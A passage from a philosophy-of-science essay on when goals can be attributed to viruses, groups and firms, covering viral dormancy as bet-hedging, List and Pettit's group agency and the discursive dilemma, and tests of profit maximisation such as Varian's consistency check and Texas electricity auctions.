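The lineage with no dormant members has the highest single-season average, but it dies out in the first bad season. Its chance of lasting ten seasons is 1 in 1,024. A lineage with a tenth of its members dormant also shrinks in the long run, even though its single-season average is 4.6.

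A single virus with utilities for its own number of copies would never prefer to hedge with a 5/9 chance of dormancy, because a gamble between two options can't have a higher expected utility than the better option. If it maximised its expected number of copies, it would always be active, since that yields 5 copies on average and dormancy yields 1. If leaving no copies was bad enough, it would always be dormant.

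It is simpler to attribute the weights to the long-run growth of the lineage than to a single virus. One can still treat the single virus as the agent by measuring its copies relative to the lineage's growth. If the rest of the lineage hedges at 5/9, each copy counts for 1/5 in a good season and 9/5 in a bad one. An active virus then has an expected value of ½ × 10 × 1/5 = 1, and a dormant virus has an expected value of ½ × 1/5 + ½ × 9/5 = 1. Because these are equal, the virus has no reason to go dormant with probability 5/9 rather than any other. Its weights also depend on what all the other viruses do.

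Maslov and Sneppen (2015), in *Well-temperate phage*, published a general version of this calculation, based on John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling. If the active phages multiply by Ω in good times and all die in bad times, which come with probability *p*, the best share to keep dormant is:

*x*\* = *p*Ω / (Ω − 1)

With *p* = 0.5 and Ω = 10, this gives 5/9. If Ω is large, the best share is close to *p*, so a phage facing a collapse one time in ten should go dormant about a tenth of the time. Hedging matters less if some active phages survive a collapse, or if phages can spread between many places that collapse independently, just as an investor with many unrelated stocks needs less cash. In either case, the best strategy may be never to go dormant.

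As the model broadly predicts, lambda goes dormant more often in starved hosts and in hosts with several phages, where the prospects for lysis are worse. But Maslov and Sneppen treat the growth rates as fixed, although real phages use up their hosts. Once phages affect one another's prospects, there may be no single best strategy. Phages with radically different strategies live in the same places on the same bacteria, and simulations in *Lytic and temperate phage naturally coexist in a dynamic population model* (Kimchi, Meir and Wingreen, 2024) suggest that this is a natural outcome. So a biologist who finds a phage that never goes dormant can't conclude that it is failing to pursue the same goal as neighbours that do.

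### Deadly strains and defective particles

The goal of spreading also helps explain how deadly some viruses become. In 1950, Australian scientists released myxoma virus, which mosquitoes carry from rabbit to rabbit, to reduce the wild rabbit population. At first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years less lethal strains had become common. (The rabbits also evolved resistance.) The usual explanation for the change in the virus is that a rabbit that dies quickly has little time to infect others, while a very mild strain produces too little virus in the skin for mosquitoes to pick up.

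Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rabbit with a deadly strain infects an average of 0.5 others a day for 8 days, one with an intermediate strain 0.4 a day for 20 days, and one with a mild strain 0.1 a day for 30 days. Multiplying rate by duration gives 4, 8 and 3 new infections per rabbit, so the intermediate strain takes over. We would predict this if we assumed the virus had a goal of spreading, but not if we assumed its goal was to kill rabbits or to spare them.

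But the myxoma lineage moved towards greater spread because selection changed which strains it contained, and no virus had to change what it did. The deadly strains kept killing rabbits quickly and became rarer. By contrast, the same phi3T phage can kill one host and lie dormant in another, depending on the peptide. Selection can also work against spread. Inside a single rabbit, a fast-growing strain may crowd out a slower one even if it kills the rabbit before a mosquito arrives.

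Defective virus particles, which have lost some of the genes they need to multiply, create a sharper conflict. They can still multiply in a cell that a complete virus has also infected, by using the complete virus's proteins. Because their genomes are shorter, the cell can often copy them faster. Suppose a cell with only complete viruses would release 1,000 of them, but a cell with both kinds releases 900 defective particles and 100 complete ones. The defective particles have multiplied successfully, but if they become too common, few cells will receive the complete virus that the defective particles need.

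Okasha discusses a similar conflict in an imaginary mouse, where a gene makes mothers kill any pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread by natural selection, but we couldn't explain the killing by what the mother wants, because it leaves her with fewer surviving pups. Similarly, we can't say what "the virus" wants in a cell that contains both complete and defective particles. We could treat them as two agents with opposed goals, as we might with the liver fluke and the ant. But a defective particle may not respond to anything. If it has a goal simply because selection favours whatever leaves more copies, then having a goal in this sense requires hardly any behaviour.

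### Applying the criteria

The criteria from earlier sections give different results for the three candidates.

| Criterion | Particle outside a cell | Infected cell | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity and persistence | no | to a limited extent | yes, through selection |
| Better prediction | no | a little | often |
| Represented goal | no | represents conditions, but no known goal | no |
| Instrumental criterion (learning what its actions lead to) | no | no sign of it | only if evolution counts as learning |
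| Selected effect | yes, for attaching to a host | yes | unclear |
| Self-maintenance | no | mostly the host's | doubtful |

Phi3T scores low on a predictive measure such as MEG. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of dormancy is 0.48 with the peptide and 0.18 without it, and the two conditions are equally common. The real figures are shares of bacteria, not chances for each infection. Under these assumptions, the highest score for any utility function that depends on the peptide and the host's fate is about 0.11, compared with 0.69 for a reliable thermostat.

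The hedging virus scores even lower. If it goes dormant with probability 5/9, its highest possible score is about 0.006, because each virus's behaviour is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. But the lineage hedges perfectly, and the share of its members that go dormant is easy to predict. A measure that scores one virus at a time will miss a goal that belongs to the lineage.

Attributing a goal to a phage also adds little to our predictions once we know its mechanism. The rule "more peptide, more dormancy" is enough to predict phi3T's behaviour. Attributing a goal is more useful when we compare phages, because lambda and phi3T both go dormant when hosts are likely to be scarce, but through quite different mechanisms. This is the kind of unity that Bennett asked for. There are exceptions, though. *Interactions between Viral Regulatory Proteins Ensure an MOI-Independent Probability of Lysogeny*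 reports that phage P1 is no more likely to go dormant when more phages infect the cell.

Phi3T meets part of Okasha's requirement for representation. The receptor's state, bound to the peptide or not, carries information about recent infections, helps determine what happens next, and can be wrong, as when an experimenter adds the peptide. But the receptor and *aimX* link a circumstance directly to a response, and nothing in the infected cell is known to specify an outcome such as "many copies" the way a thermostat's dial specifies a temperature.

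Phi3T would probably also fail the instrumental criterion. If an experimenter always added fresh bacteria when the peptide concentration was high, lysis would then produce more copies, but an individual phage has no known way of learning this. Over many generations, mutants that ignored the peptide might take over, but that would be a change in the lineage.

The two accounts of what makes a goal a system's own differ most clearly on viruses. On the selection account, phi3T's response has a goal of its own, because selection favoured the response for its effect on the phage's reproduction. On the self-maintenance account, a virus is a poor candidate at every stage. The particle doesn't repair itself, the host does most of the infected cell's upkeep, and lysis destroys the cell. A defender of viruses could say that the lineage maintains itself by passing through one host after another, but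 the same reasoning would attribute the salmon's goals to its lineage.

So the goal of spreading applies best to the viral lineage, while the infected cell is the system that responds to its surroundings. The cell's inner states cause its behaviour, but they concern the peptide and the host's condition. Long-run spread explains the lineage's hedging, but the lineage has no inner state that specifies spread and causes the behaviour. "The virus wants to spread" is therefore a useful description of many viruses, and on the selection account it can be literally true. Anyone who requires a goal to be an inner cause of behaviour should reject it, even for phi3T.

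## When does a group have goals apart from its members?

The sentence "the firm wants to enter the market" may only summarise what the firm's directors want. But philosophers who call a firm a group agent think it has beliefs and goals that can differ from those of everyone in it.

The best-known defence of this claim is the book *Group Agency* (2011) by Christian List and Philip Pettit. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, they hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions:

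- It has representational states, such as beliefs about how things are.
- It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences about how things should be.
- It can process these states and act on them.

List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can all meet these conditions. As functionalists, they think a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The tidying robot has no brain, but its sensors play part of the role of beliefs. In a firm, a sales forecast could play the role of a belief if managers rely on it and revise it when new figures arrive, and a target the board sets could play the role of a desire.

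However, a firm whose staff carry out the founder's wishes could also meet the conditions. Pettit admits that we might describe such a firm as one powerful person with many helpers. He and List rely on a puzzle about voting to show that a group can have a view of its own.

### Three directors and one launch

Suppose three directors are deciding whether to launch a product. They agree that they should launch it if and only if it is safe and its market is large enough.

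| | Safe? | Market large enough? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts both reasons for launching and refuses to launch, even though each director's own views are consistent. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because the board must sometimes choose between following the majority on each question and being consistent. The dilemma generalises a problem that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described in courts with several judges.

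A different voting rule might seem to be the answer, but List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule for combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of consistent views that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
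- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, and never contradicts itself.

The theorem applies whenever the group has to judge two independent propositions and their conjunction, as our directors do. The proof for three directors uses anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of votes for a proposition matters, and that the same numbers are enough for every proposition, including negations. Suppose two votes are enough. Then one vote is not enough, because a 2–1 split would make the board accept both a proposition and its negation. So the board accepts that the product is safe and the market large enough but rejects the launch, which is inconsistent. Now suppose two votes are not enough. Then one vote must be enough, because otherwise the board would have no view after a 2–1 split. So the board concludes that the product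 is unsafe and the market too small but approves the launch, which is also inconsistent.

Some rules give consistent group judgments if the conditions are weakened. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, consider rules that may treat different propositions differently, as long as no single member dictates the results and the group accepts whatever all its members accept. Whether such a rule exists depends on how the propositions are connected. Our board could say yes to a question only if all three directors do, and otherwise say no. It would then say no on safety, the market and the launch, and these answers are consistent with each other. But any director could veto a yes, so the board would have to call a product unsafe if one director doubted its safety.

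Another solution is to restrict the members' views. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that majority voting avoids the problem if we can line up the members so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. This is impossible for our directors because each is alone in their view on one question, Carla on safety, Ben on the market and Ana on the launch. A director who is alone on a question must stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends for the three of them.

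### Deciding by premises

The board could also vote only on safety and the market, and base the launch decision on those results. Under this premise-based procedure, it launches the product, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

The board could instead vote only on the launch and reject it. But Moen (2019) points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that a conclusion-based procedure may leave the premises undecided. The board would not have decided whether the product was unsafe or the market too small, so we couldn't predict what it would do if the market grew.

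A group that decides by premises can adopt a view that all its members reject. Suppose a firm lets its engineers decide whether a product is safe and its sales staff decide whether the market is large enough. The engineers all think the product is safe but the market is too small. The sales staff all think the market is large enough but the product is unsafe. The firm therefore launches the product, although all of them oppose the launch.

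Pettit prefers a procedure that lets members reconsider. In the "straw vote" he describes in *Five elements of group agency*, members vote on each question in turn and check the result against their earlier votes. If they conflict, the members discuss which vote to reverse. Our directors would discover the conflict when they voted on the launch. They could resolve it by launching, by deciding that the product was unsafe, or by deciding that the market was too small. Each option overrules a majority on some question, and the votes do not determine which one to choose. Pettit concludes that a group like this has to make up its own mind.

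Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that declares purposes will face the dilemma and have to resolve it by reasoning as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because it seems that only an existing agent could undertake to reason as a group. The straw vote suggests an answer, since Ana, Ben and Carla can each decide to go along with the procedure if the others do, without an earlier decision by the board.

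### Preferences that go in a circle

The launch puzzle is about judgments, but a similar problem arises for preferences, which are closer to goals. Suppose the directors can launch the product now, delay it or sell the design to another firm.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | launch | delay | sell |
| Ben | delay | sell | launch |
| Carla | sell | launch | delay |

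Ana and Carla prefer launching to delaying, Ana and Ben prefer delaying to selling, and Ben and Carla prefer selling to launching. The majority's preferences therefore go in a circle, although no director's do. Nicolas de Condorcet, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Choice Theory* names as one of the field's eighteenth-century pioneers, discovered this paradox. No utilities fit the majority's preferences, because the utility of launching would have to be higher than itself.

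If the directors vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option introduced last wins. As chair, Ana could get her launch by first asking the board to choose between delaying and selling. An outsider who saw only the result might think the board most wanted to launch, but the result depended on the order of the votes.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. His theorem concerns procedures that turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives four conditions:

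- The procedure must handle any individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too.
- No one person's strict preferences may always decide the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all four.

Arrow's theorem allows groups to have consistent preferences, but shows that they can't always get them in a way that meets these conditions. Ana's launch could still become the board's goal if the directors then budget, hire staff and settle later questions accordingly. If they reopened the question every week and kept cycling through the same options, it would be hard to say that the board had any goal for the product.

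### Markets and traffic jams

Groups that never vote can also seem to have goals. When frost destroys much of the coffee crop, the price rises until supply and demand balance again, as if the market were trying to balance them. This pattern depends on the traders' own aims, since they respond to prices for their own benefit and don't have to consider what would balance the market.

Traffic can block an ambulance as effectively as a planned blockade by protesters, but each driver just wants to get somewhere, and the traffic is not an agent. People pursuing their own goals can produce many patterns that look purposeful, so such a pattern is weak evidence that the group itself has a goal.

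Pettit argues in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) that, in practice, to establish that a group is an agent we need evidence of how it deals with other people, not just with its surroundings. He concludes that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments.

*Five elements of group agency* explains what a commitment involves. Someone who says they intend to do something and then doesn't do it can claim that they misjudged their own intentions or that they changed their mind. If they "avow" the intention, they give up the excuse that they misjudged it, and if they "pledge" it, they also give up the excuse that they changed their mind.

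A board that resolves to launch in May can't later say that it misjudged its own intentions, because the resolution created the intention. Unlike a traffic jam, a board can also commit to not changing its mind if it has enough to gain from being reliable, for instance because a bank will then lend it money.

Pettit (2023) says that a group could be an agent without the ability to make commitments, but that any group organised in the way he describes will have this ability, and that most group agents probably need it to do their work. It therefore seems better to treat the ability as evidence of agency than as part of what agency is.

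### Groups without a spokesperson

On Pettit's account, a human group needs a "voice" to be an agent. The voice settles what the group believes and wants, and it could be a single spokesperson or a procedure such as the straw vote. Members must knowingly go along with what the voice requires, but not necessarily willingly, so a worker whose only alternative is starvation can still be part of a group agent.

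A beehive can't speak for itself or promise anything, but Pettit counts it as an agent because it finds food, chooses nest sites and copes with danger in many different circumstances. He compares the bees to the cells of an animal, since they play their parts more or less mechanically. So behaviour alone can show that some groups are agents. He thinks human groups are different because their members are responsible for what they do and don't act together by reflex.

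Pettit also describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together but are not a group agent, because nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead.

A group can be much more flexible than this without having a voice. Suppose ten rival petrol stations keep their prices high without discussing it, because each owner expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. If one station cuts its price, the rest do the same until it gives up. Their prices may be the same as if one company owned all ten. Pettit's test distinguishes the two cases, because a customer can sign a contract with the company but not with the ten rivals together. This seems right, since each owner's interests explain the rivals' prices without assuming that the group has a goal of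 its own.

A gang of burglars is a harder case. Suppose five friends have worked together for years without a leader or formal votes. They choose houses together, adapt to new alarms and replace members who leave, but they never deal with outsiders as a gang. Pettit could say that their discussions give the gang a voice and that they make commitments to one another. But if they came to work by habit alone, they might behave just as before without a voice. It would be strange if the gang stopped being an agent merely because its members no longer needed to talk. A voice is therefore more convincing as evidence that a group is an agent than as a requirement for being one.

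### When directors lie

List and Pettit know that members may vote dishonestly to get their way, but Moen argues that they underestimate how much this damages their theory. He uses Dennett's test of predictive success, which List and Pettit also accept.

In our example, Ben thinks the product is safe but opposes the launch. If the board decides by premises and everyone votes honestly, it launches the product. If Ben instead votes that the product is unsafe, the board finds it unsafe by two votes to one and doesn't launch it. The board's official view is then that the product is unsafe, although two of its three directors believe it is safe. We can explain this view by Ben's wish to stop the launch, but not by supposing that the board followed the evidence.

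In Moen's own example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them vote against this claim so that the party can reject a policy of cutting emissions. But the same two deny that the party should support the policy if the claim is true, so the party could have rejected the policy even if they had voted honestly. Ben's lie supports Moen's case better because it changes the result.

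List and Pettit show that members have no reason to lie if the group treats each proposition independently and extra support for a proposition can never turn its acceptance into rejection. But the discursive dilemma arises because the propositions are connected. List and Pettit instead suggest encouraging members to care more about getting the reasons right than about getting the outcome they want. Moen replies that this makes group agency depend on ideal members, when the theory was supposed to help us understand real groups.

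Moen is right that a group's official view can be a poor guide to the evidence it has, but that view may still help us predict the group's behaviour. If the firm pays its engineers to make the product safer, we can predict this from the board's official belief that the product is unsafe. If the firm goes on selling similar products without any safety work, Ben's motives are a better guide to what it does.

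Individuals also deny inconvenient facts. Moen replies that a person's self-deception is not the work of smaller agents inside them, each with its own strategy. People and groups do differ in this way, but on a test of predictive success the difference matters only if it makes groups harder to predict. Moen argues that it does, using constructed examples, which can't show how often this happens.

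### Action without a group mind

Some philosophers accept that groups act but deny that they have minds. Silver notes in *Group Action Without Group Minds* that people who believe in group minds usually accept functionalism, while their opponents usually reject it. In 1978 Ned Block argued against functionalism by imagining the people of China organised to interact just as the neurons in a brain do. Many readers find it hard to believe that such a nation would feel pain.

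Silver tries to avoid this dispute. He keeps the standard view that an agent's reasons must explain its actions through events that cause them. But he argues that these events need only be internal to the agent, not mental. His example is Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods. Amazon's strategy to enter the grocery business explains the purchase. The strategy led analysts to look for firms to buy, and directors considered Whole Foods in light of it. It could therefore guide Amazon's actions through its employees' minds, without Amazon having a mind of its own.

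On this view, it is strictly false that Amazon wanted to be in the grocery business, but the purchase can still succeed or fail by the standard the strategy sets. Amazon has no goal if goals must be mental states, but its strategy could be a goal if a goal only has to be an internal state that specifies an outcome and guides behaviour. That goal could differ from the employees' personal goals, since an analyst may follow the strategy only to earn a salary.

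### Do group beliefs belong with human beliefs?

Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, is more sceptical. He doubts that firms have beliefs of the same kind as human beliefs, although economists may successfully describe firms as having beliefs. He thinks two systems are likely to belong to the same kind if scientists can adapt a good model of one into a good model of the other, and the features the models share still help to explain both systems. Physicists adapt a model in this way when they add friction to the equation for a simple pendulum. A model of rational choice might fit both a firm's investments and a person's household budget, but it covers only a small part of what psychologists know about people, and the rest is unlikely to fit the firm.

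Rupert also thinks most groups do too few things to count as intelligent. A basketball team plays basketball and the US Supreme Court decides cases, but neither does much else as a group. A person is more flexible than any specialised part of their mind, whereas a group is usually less flexible than its members. This objection is weaker against a large corporation, which may design products, lend money, fight lawsuits and lobby governments.

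Rupert's other objection is that group beliefs are unnecessary. Suppose all the judges of an appeal court vote to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes that the defendant is guilty. One may feel bound by precedent, and another may fear a riot if the defendant goes free. Once we know their reasons, we can explain the decision without attributing a belief to the court. List and Pettit reply that the relation between a group and its members is often too complicated to follow person by person. Rupert answers that we can tell whom to lobby from the procedures List and Pettit themselves describe. For example, someone could stop our board from launching the product by persuading Ana or Ben that it was unsafe.

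Explaining a group's decision by its members' reasons works well for a small board on a single occasion. It is less convincing for a court that keeps following a precedent after all the judges who set it have retired. We can still explain each decision by the reasons of the current judges, but describing the court as committed to the precedent captures what stays the same as the judges change. Rupert could reply that the later judges simply share a respect for precedent. But his argument from natural kinds doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a group could have goals of some kind, even if its states were unlike human beliefs and desires.

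### What makes a group one individual?

Before we can attribute a goal to a group, we need to identify the group, and a list of its members is not enough. The same ten people could make up both a chess club and a charity's committee, and the two groups would have different goals. The club could also continue after all ten had left. Pettit therefore emphasises the procedures by which a group forms and revises its attitudes, since these can stay in place as the members change.

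Other philosophers start from individuality. Rovane (2019) holds that a group agent exists when a group of human beings meets the condition for being an individual agent. In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) approaches the question through autonomy and individuality, using ideas from enactivism, the tradition behind Barandiaran and colleagues' account of organisms.

Rupert offers a more formal measure of whether a collection of mechanisms is one cognitive system. For each kind of intelligent behaviour, it uses the probabilities that some mechanisms contribute when others do. Four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour give 50 of these probabilities. The system consists of the mechanisms that appear most often in the combinations with high probabilities.

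Rupert developed the measure for individual minds, but it doesn't depend on where the mechanisms are. In a firm, the finance, legal and sales departments might contribute in overlapping combinations to pricing, hiring and lawsuits, while a company that delivers paper would rarely be part of those combinations. The rescuers on the beach do only one thing together, which is too little to apply the measure to. Rupert treats a high degree of integration as necessary but not sufficient for cognition, because some chemical systems may have it too.

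Integration can also exist at more than one level. Suppose a subsidiary has its own board and signs its own contracts, but belongs to a larger company. Both companies might pass Pettit's test of commitment, so one group agent could be part of another. If the subsidiary promised its workers to keep a factory open while the parent company promised its shareholders to close it, we couldn't say what "the firm" wanted without specifying which of the two we meant.

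## Do firms maximise profit or anything else?

An economist who says that a firm maximises profit may mean that its managers are trying to, that competition drives out firms that don't, or only that the assumption leads to good predictions. These claims need different evidence because they rely on different criteria for having a goal.

### Intention, survival and prediction

The claim that managers try to maximise profit requires a represented goal, such as a plan or budget that specifies profit and guides what staff do. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) objected that this goal does not determine what managers should do in an uncertain world. Suppose one product would earn 5 for certain, while another has equal chances of earning 14 and losing 2. The risky product earns more on average (6), but half the time it earns less. Alchian considered it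 nonsense to ask which of two such options is the maximum. Managers can still maximise average profit, but only if they give no weight to risk.

Alchian therefore looked at which firms survive rather than at their motives. Loss-making firms disappear and profitable ones continue, whatever their managers want. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the traffic shifts there too, even though no traveller has changed route.

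The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every manager truthfully says that this didn't affect how many workers they employ. Costs rise most for firms that use many workers per machine, so more of those firms fail. The average surviving firm then has fewer workers per machine, even though no individual firm has changed. The myxoma virus population changed in the same way.

On this version of the claim, making money is the selected effect of the methods that survive. But a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one. Competition favours the best of the methods firms have actually tried, even if all of them are poor. Long survival can also be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses coins until the winner of the first toss is level with their partner again.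 After ten years of tossing once a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, we can learn little about a firm's methods from the fact that it has lasted a century unless we know how many firms started out.

Alchian expected real firms to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up, and to proceed by trial and error rather than act at random. Neither method necessarily leads to the best result, just as a near-sighted grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock in a heap without reaching the top of the heap. Even so, mainstream economists value Alchian's article as a defence of maximisation, while evolutionary economists value it as a revival of their own approach, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009).

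Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by its predictions. He thought that asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as good a test of it as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that he calculates the angles, although he doesn't. This is close to Dennett's criterion, but Dennett would conclude that a firm we can reliably predict this way wants profit, while Friedman claimed only that it behaves as if it did.

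By this standard, the best description of a firm can change with the question. Friedman expected that we could predict the effect of a cigarette tax by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, each too small to affect the market price. The same assumption would have failed under price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the law held prices down, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the manufacturers made substantially more. Friedman thought they did this to keep their market share and the prestige of their brands. They may have been protecting their later profits, but then "the firm maximises profit" predicts nothing until we know how far ahead the firm looks.

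### A test that needs only prices and quantities

If a firm maximises profit, its past choices should at least be consistent with one another. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to check this from a record of prices and quantities. For every pair of periods s and t, the record must satisfy:

pₜ · yₜ ≥ pₜ · yₛ

Here yₜ lists what the firm produced and used in period t, with inputs as negative numbers, and pₜ lists the prices. The dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results, which gives the profit. So at each period's prices, the plan the firm chose must earn at least as much as any plan it chose in another period would have earned.

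Suppose a firm's technology stays the same for two years. In year 1, a unit of output sells for 2 and a unit of input costs 1, and the firm makes 5 units of output from 4 units of input. In year 2, the price of output falls to 1, and the firm makes 2.5 units from 2 units of input.

| | Profit at year 1's prices | Profit at year 2's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1's plan | 6 | 1 |
| Year 2's plan | 3 | 0.5 |

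The firm earned 6 in year 1 and 0.5 in year 2. Its choice in year 1 passes, because year 2's plan would have earned only 3. Its choice in year 2 fails, because repeating year 1's plan would have earned 1. Each unit still made money after the price fell, so by halving production the firm earned half of what it could have that year.

In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) measures a firm's failure to maximise profit by the extra profit it could have made, which here is 1 ÷ 0.5 − 1, or 100 per cent. He thinks it very unlikely that any firm maximises exactly, and suggests 5 per cent as a reasonable limit for calling a firm more or less a maximiser.

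A firm that maximises profit can still fail the test. If the better plan came from a later year, the firm might not have known how to carry it out earlier. The test also assumes that the firm's choices don't affect prices. If making 5 units in year 2 would have pushed the price of output below 0.9, the smaller plan would have been more profitable.

If a firm passes, we can always construct a technology that would have made its choices the most profitable ones available, but the firm's real technology may have been different. A firm that made 5 units from 4 every year would pass at any prices, even if it ignored far better plans, because its record contains no other plan for comparison. We can choose a technology that fits the firm much as we can choose a utility function that fits a stone. A pass also doesn't reveal the firm's motives, since it might have copied all its plans from a competitor.

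### Bidding for electricity in Texas

A stricter test compares a firm's profit with the most it could have earned, which requires data on its costs. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had such data for power companies in Texas. These companies sold most of their electricity by contract, but 2 to 5 per cent of it went through an auction that kept supply equal to demand. For each hour, a company could offer to raise or cut its output by different amounts at different prices.

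Hortaçsu and Puller studied weekday evening auctions from September 2001 to January 2003. They calculated each company's most profitable bids, given its rivals' bids. They then measured how much each company gained compared with not bidding, as a share of the most it could have gained.

| Company | Possible gain ($ per hour) | Actual gain ($ per hour) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 3,422 | 79% |
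| City of Bryan | 488 | 221 | 45% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 1,243 | 39% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 2,380 | 140 | 6% |

Reliant did best of the 35 companies, and two did worse than they would have by staying out. The usual mistake was to bid so cautiously that the company rarely traded. Guadalupe had a unit with adjustable output that could generate power for $28 per megawatt-hour. In one auction it offered no extra power until the price reached $33, and it would not cut its output and buy replacement power until the price fell to $11. At $20, it would have saved $8 on every megawatt-hour it bought instead of producing.

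A simple rule based on bids from three days earlier would have earned the companies an average of $1,193 an hour, almost as much as the $1,204 available with perfect hindsight. Hindsight is therefore a fair standard, even though companies can't see their rivals' bids in advance. However, the auction was a small part of the business. If the companies did as well as possible on their contracts, they achieved about 80 per cent of their potential overall, on average.

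### Mistakes and other goals

A firm can have profit as a goal without maximising it, just as a mouse can want cheese and sometimes take a wrong turn. When a firm makes less profit than it could, it may be pursuing profit badly or pursuing something else. Its behaviour alone fits either explanation, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

In Texas, other evidence suggests that the companies made mistakes or found it too expensive to avoid them. Larger companies tended to do better. One market participant said that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year, or about $114 an hour, to run. The city utility in Denton could have gained at most $31 an hour from the auction, so its own bidding operation would have lost money. Cost explains Guadalupe's behaviour less well, since it gave up more than $2,200 an hour, though Hortaçsu and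 Puller studied only a peak hour.

If other goals explained the shortfall, we might expect city-owned utilities to do worse than investor-owned ones of similar size. They did slightly better, though the difference may be due to chance. Several bidders also told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had worked, and that they found the analysis useful. They would have had little use for it if they weren't trying to make money from the auction.

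Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, attribute the mistakes to companies' beliefs about their rivals. In their model, companies at the lowest level bid without thinking strategically. Those one level up assume all their rivals are at the lowest level and choose their best bids accordingly. Each higher level assumes its rivals are some mixture of the levels below. Every company above the lowest level therefore pursues profit, but its beliefs about its rivals may be false. Size was the strongest predictor of a company's level, and managers' education also mattered.

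A two-month outage at a nuclear plant tested the model. With less power available, each company's bids had more effect on the price, and only the companies rated as sophisticated in the model adjusted to this. Even when the researchers fitted the model without data from the outage, it predicted profits during the outage better than the assumption that every company bids as well as possible. So by Friedman's own standard, the model is a better theory than the usual assumption. The outage also resembles a test of Dickinson's instrumental criterion, because it changed the effects of the companies' actions and only some companies responded.

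How quickly such mistakes disappear is less clear. Hortaçsu and Puller found that performance improved by about 3 percentage points every 100 days, but the later study found no substantial learning. British companies seem to have learned more after Britain deregulated its electricity market. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite research showing that a model of fully strategic bidding could explain the companies' bids after three to four years.

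Retail prices are harder to interpret. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although the stores' customers and competitors vary widely. In the textbook model, if raising an item's price by 1 per cent loses a store *e* per cent of its sales, the most profitable price is *e*/(*e* − 1) times the cost of supplying it. An item that costs $1 should sell for $2 where *e* is 2, but for $1.50 where *e* is 3. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain earns $16 million a year less than it would if it set the most profitable prices in each store. However, the differences in average prices between chains are roughly what profit maximisation would predict.

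People in the industry often explained uniform prices by managerial inertia or concern for the brand's image, according to *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*. Inertia would be a failure to pursue profit, but protecting the brand could be a way to pursue long-term profit. In the first version of the paper, DellaVigna and Gentzkow found most support for an explanation based on the fixed costs of managing prices, which resemble the cost of a bidding operation in Texas.

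Uniform prices can also be profitable, because they may soften competition between chains. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a study of 11 million observations of digital camera sales in 1,600 markets, which found that national prices can earn large chains more than local ones, depending on the competition. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, show that uniformity also varies between products in the same food category, so a single explanation for a chain's whole range may be too simple.

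The economist David Romer studied professional American football teams, whose success is easier to measure than a firm's. On fourth down, a team has one last chance to gain the distance it needs to keep the ball, and it often kicks instead. Suppose a team is 2 yards from the goal line. A kick is almost certain to score 3 points, while an attempt at a touchdown has a 3 in 7 chance of scoring 7, so each is worth about 3 points on average. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start in a bad position, right in front of their own goal line, so the attempt is the better choice early in a game. Romer estimated the value of different field positions from records of real games and found that teams kicked far more often than was best for winning.

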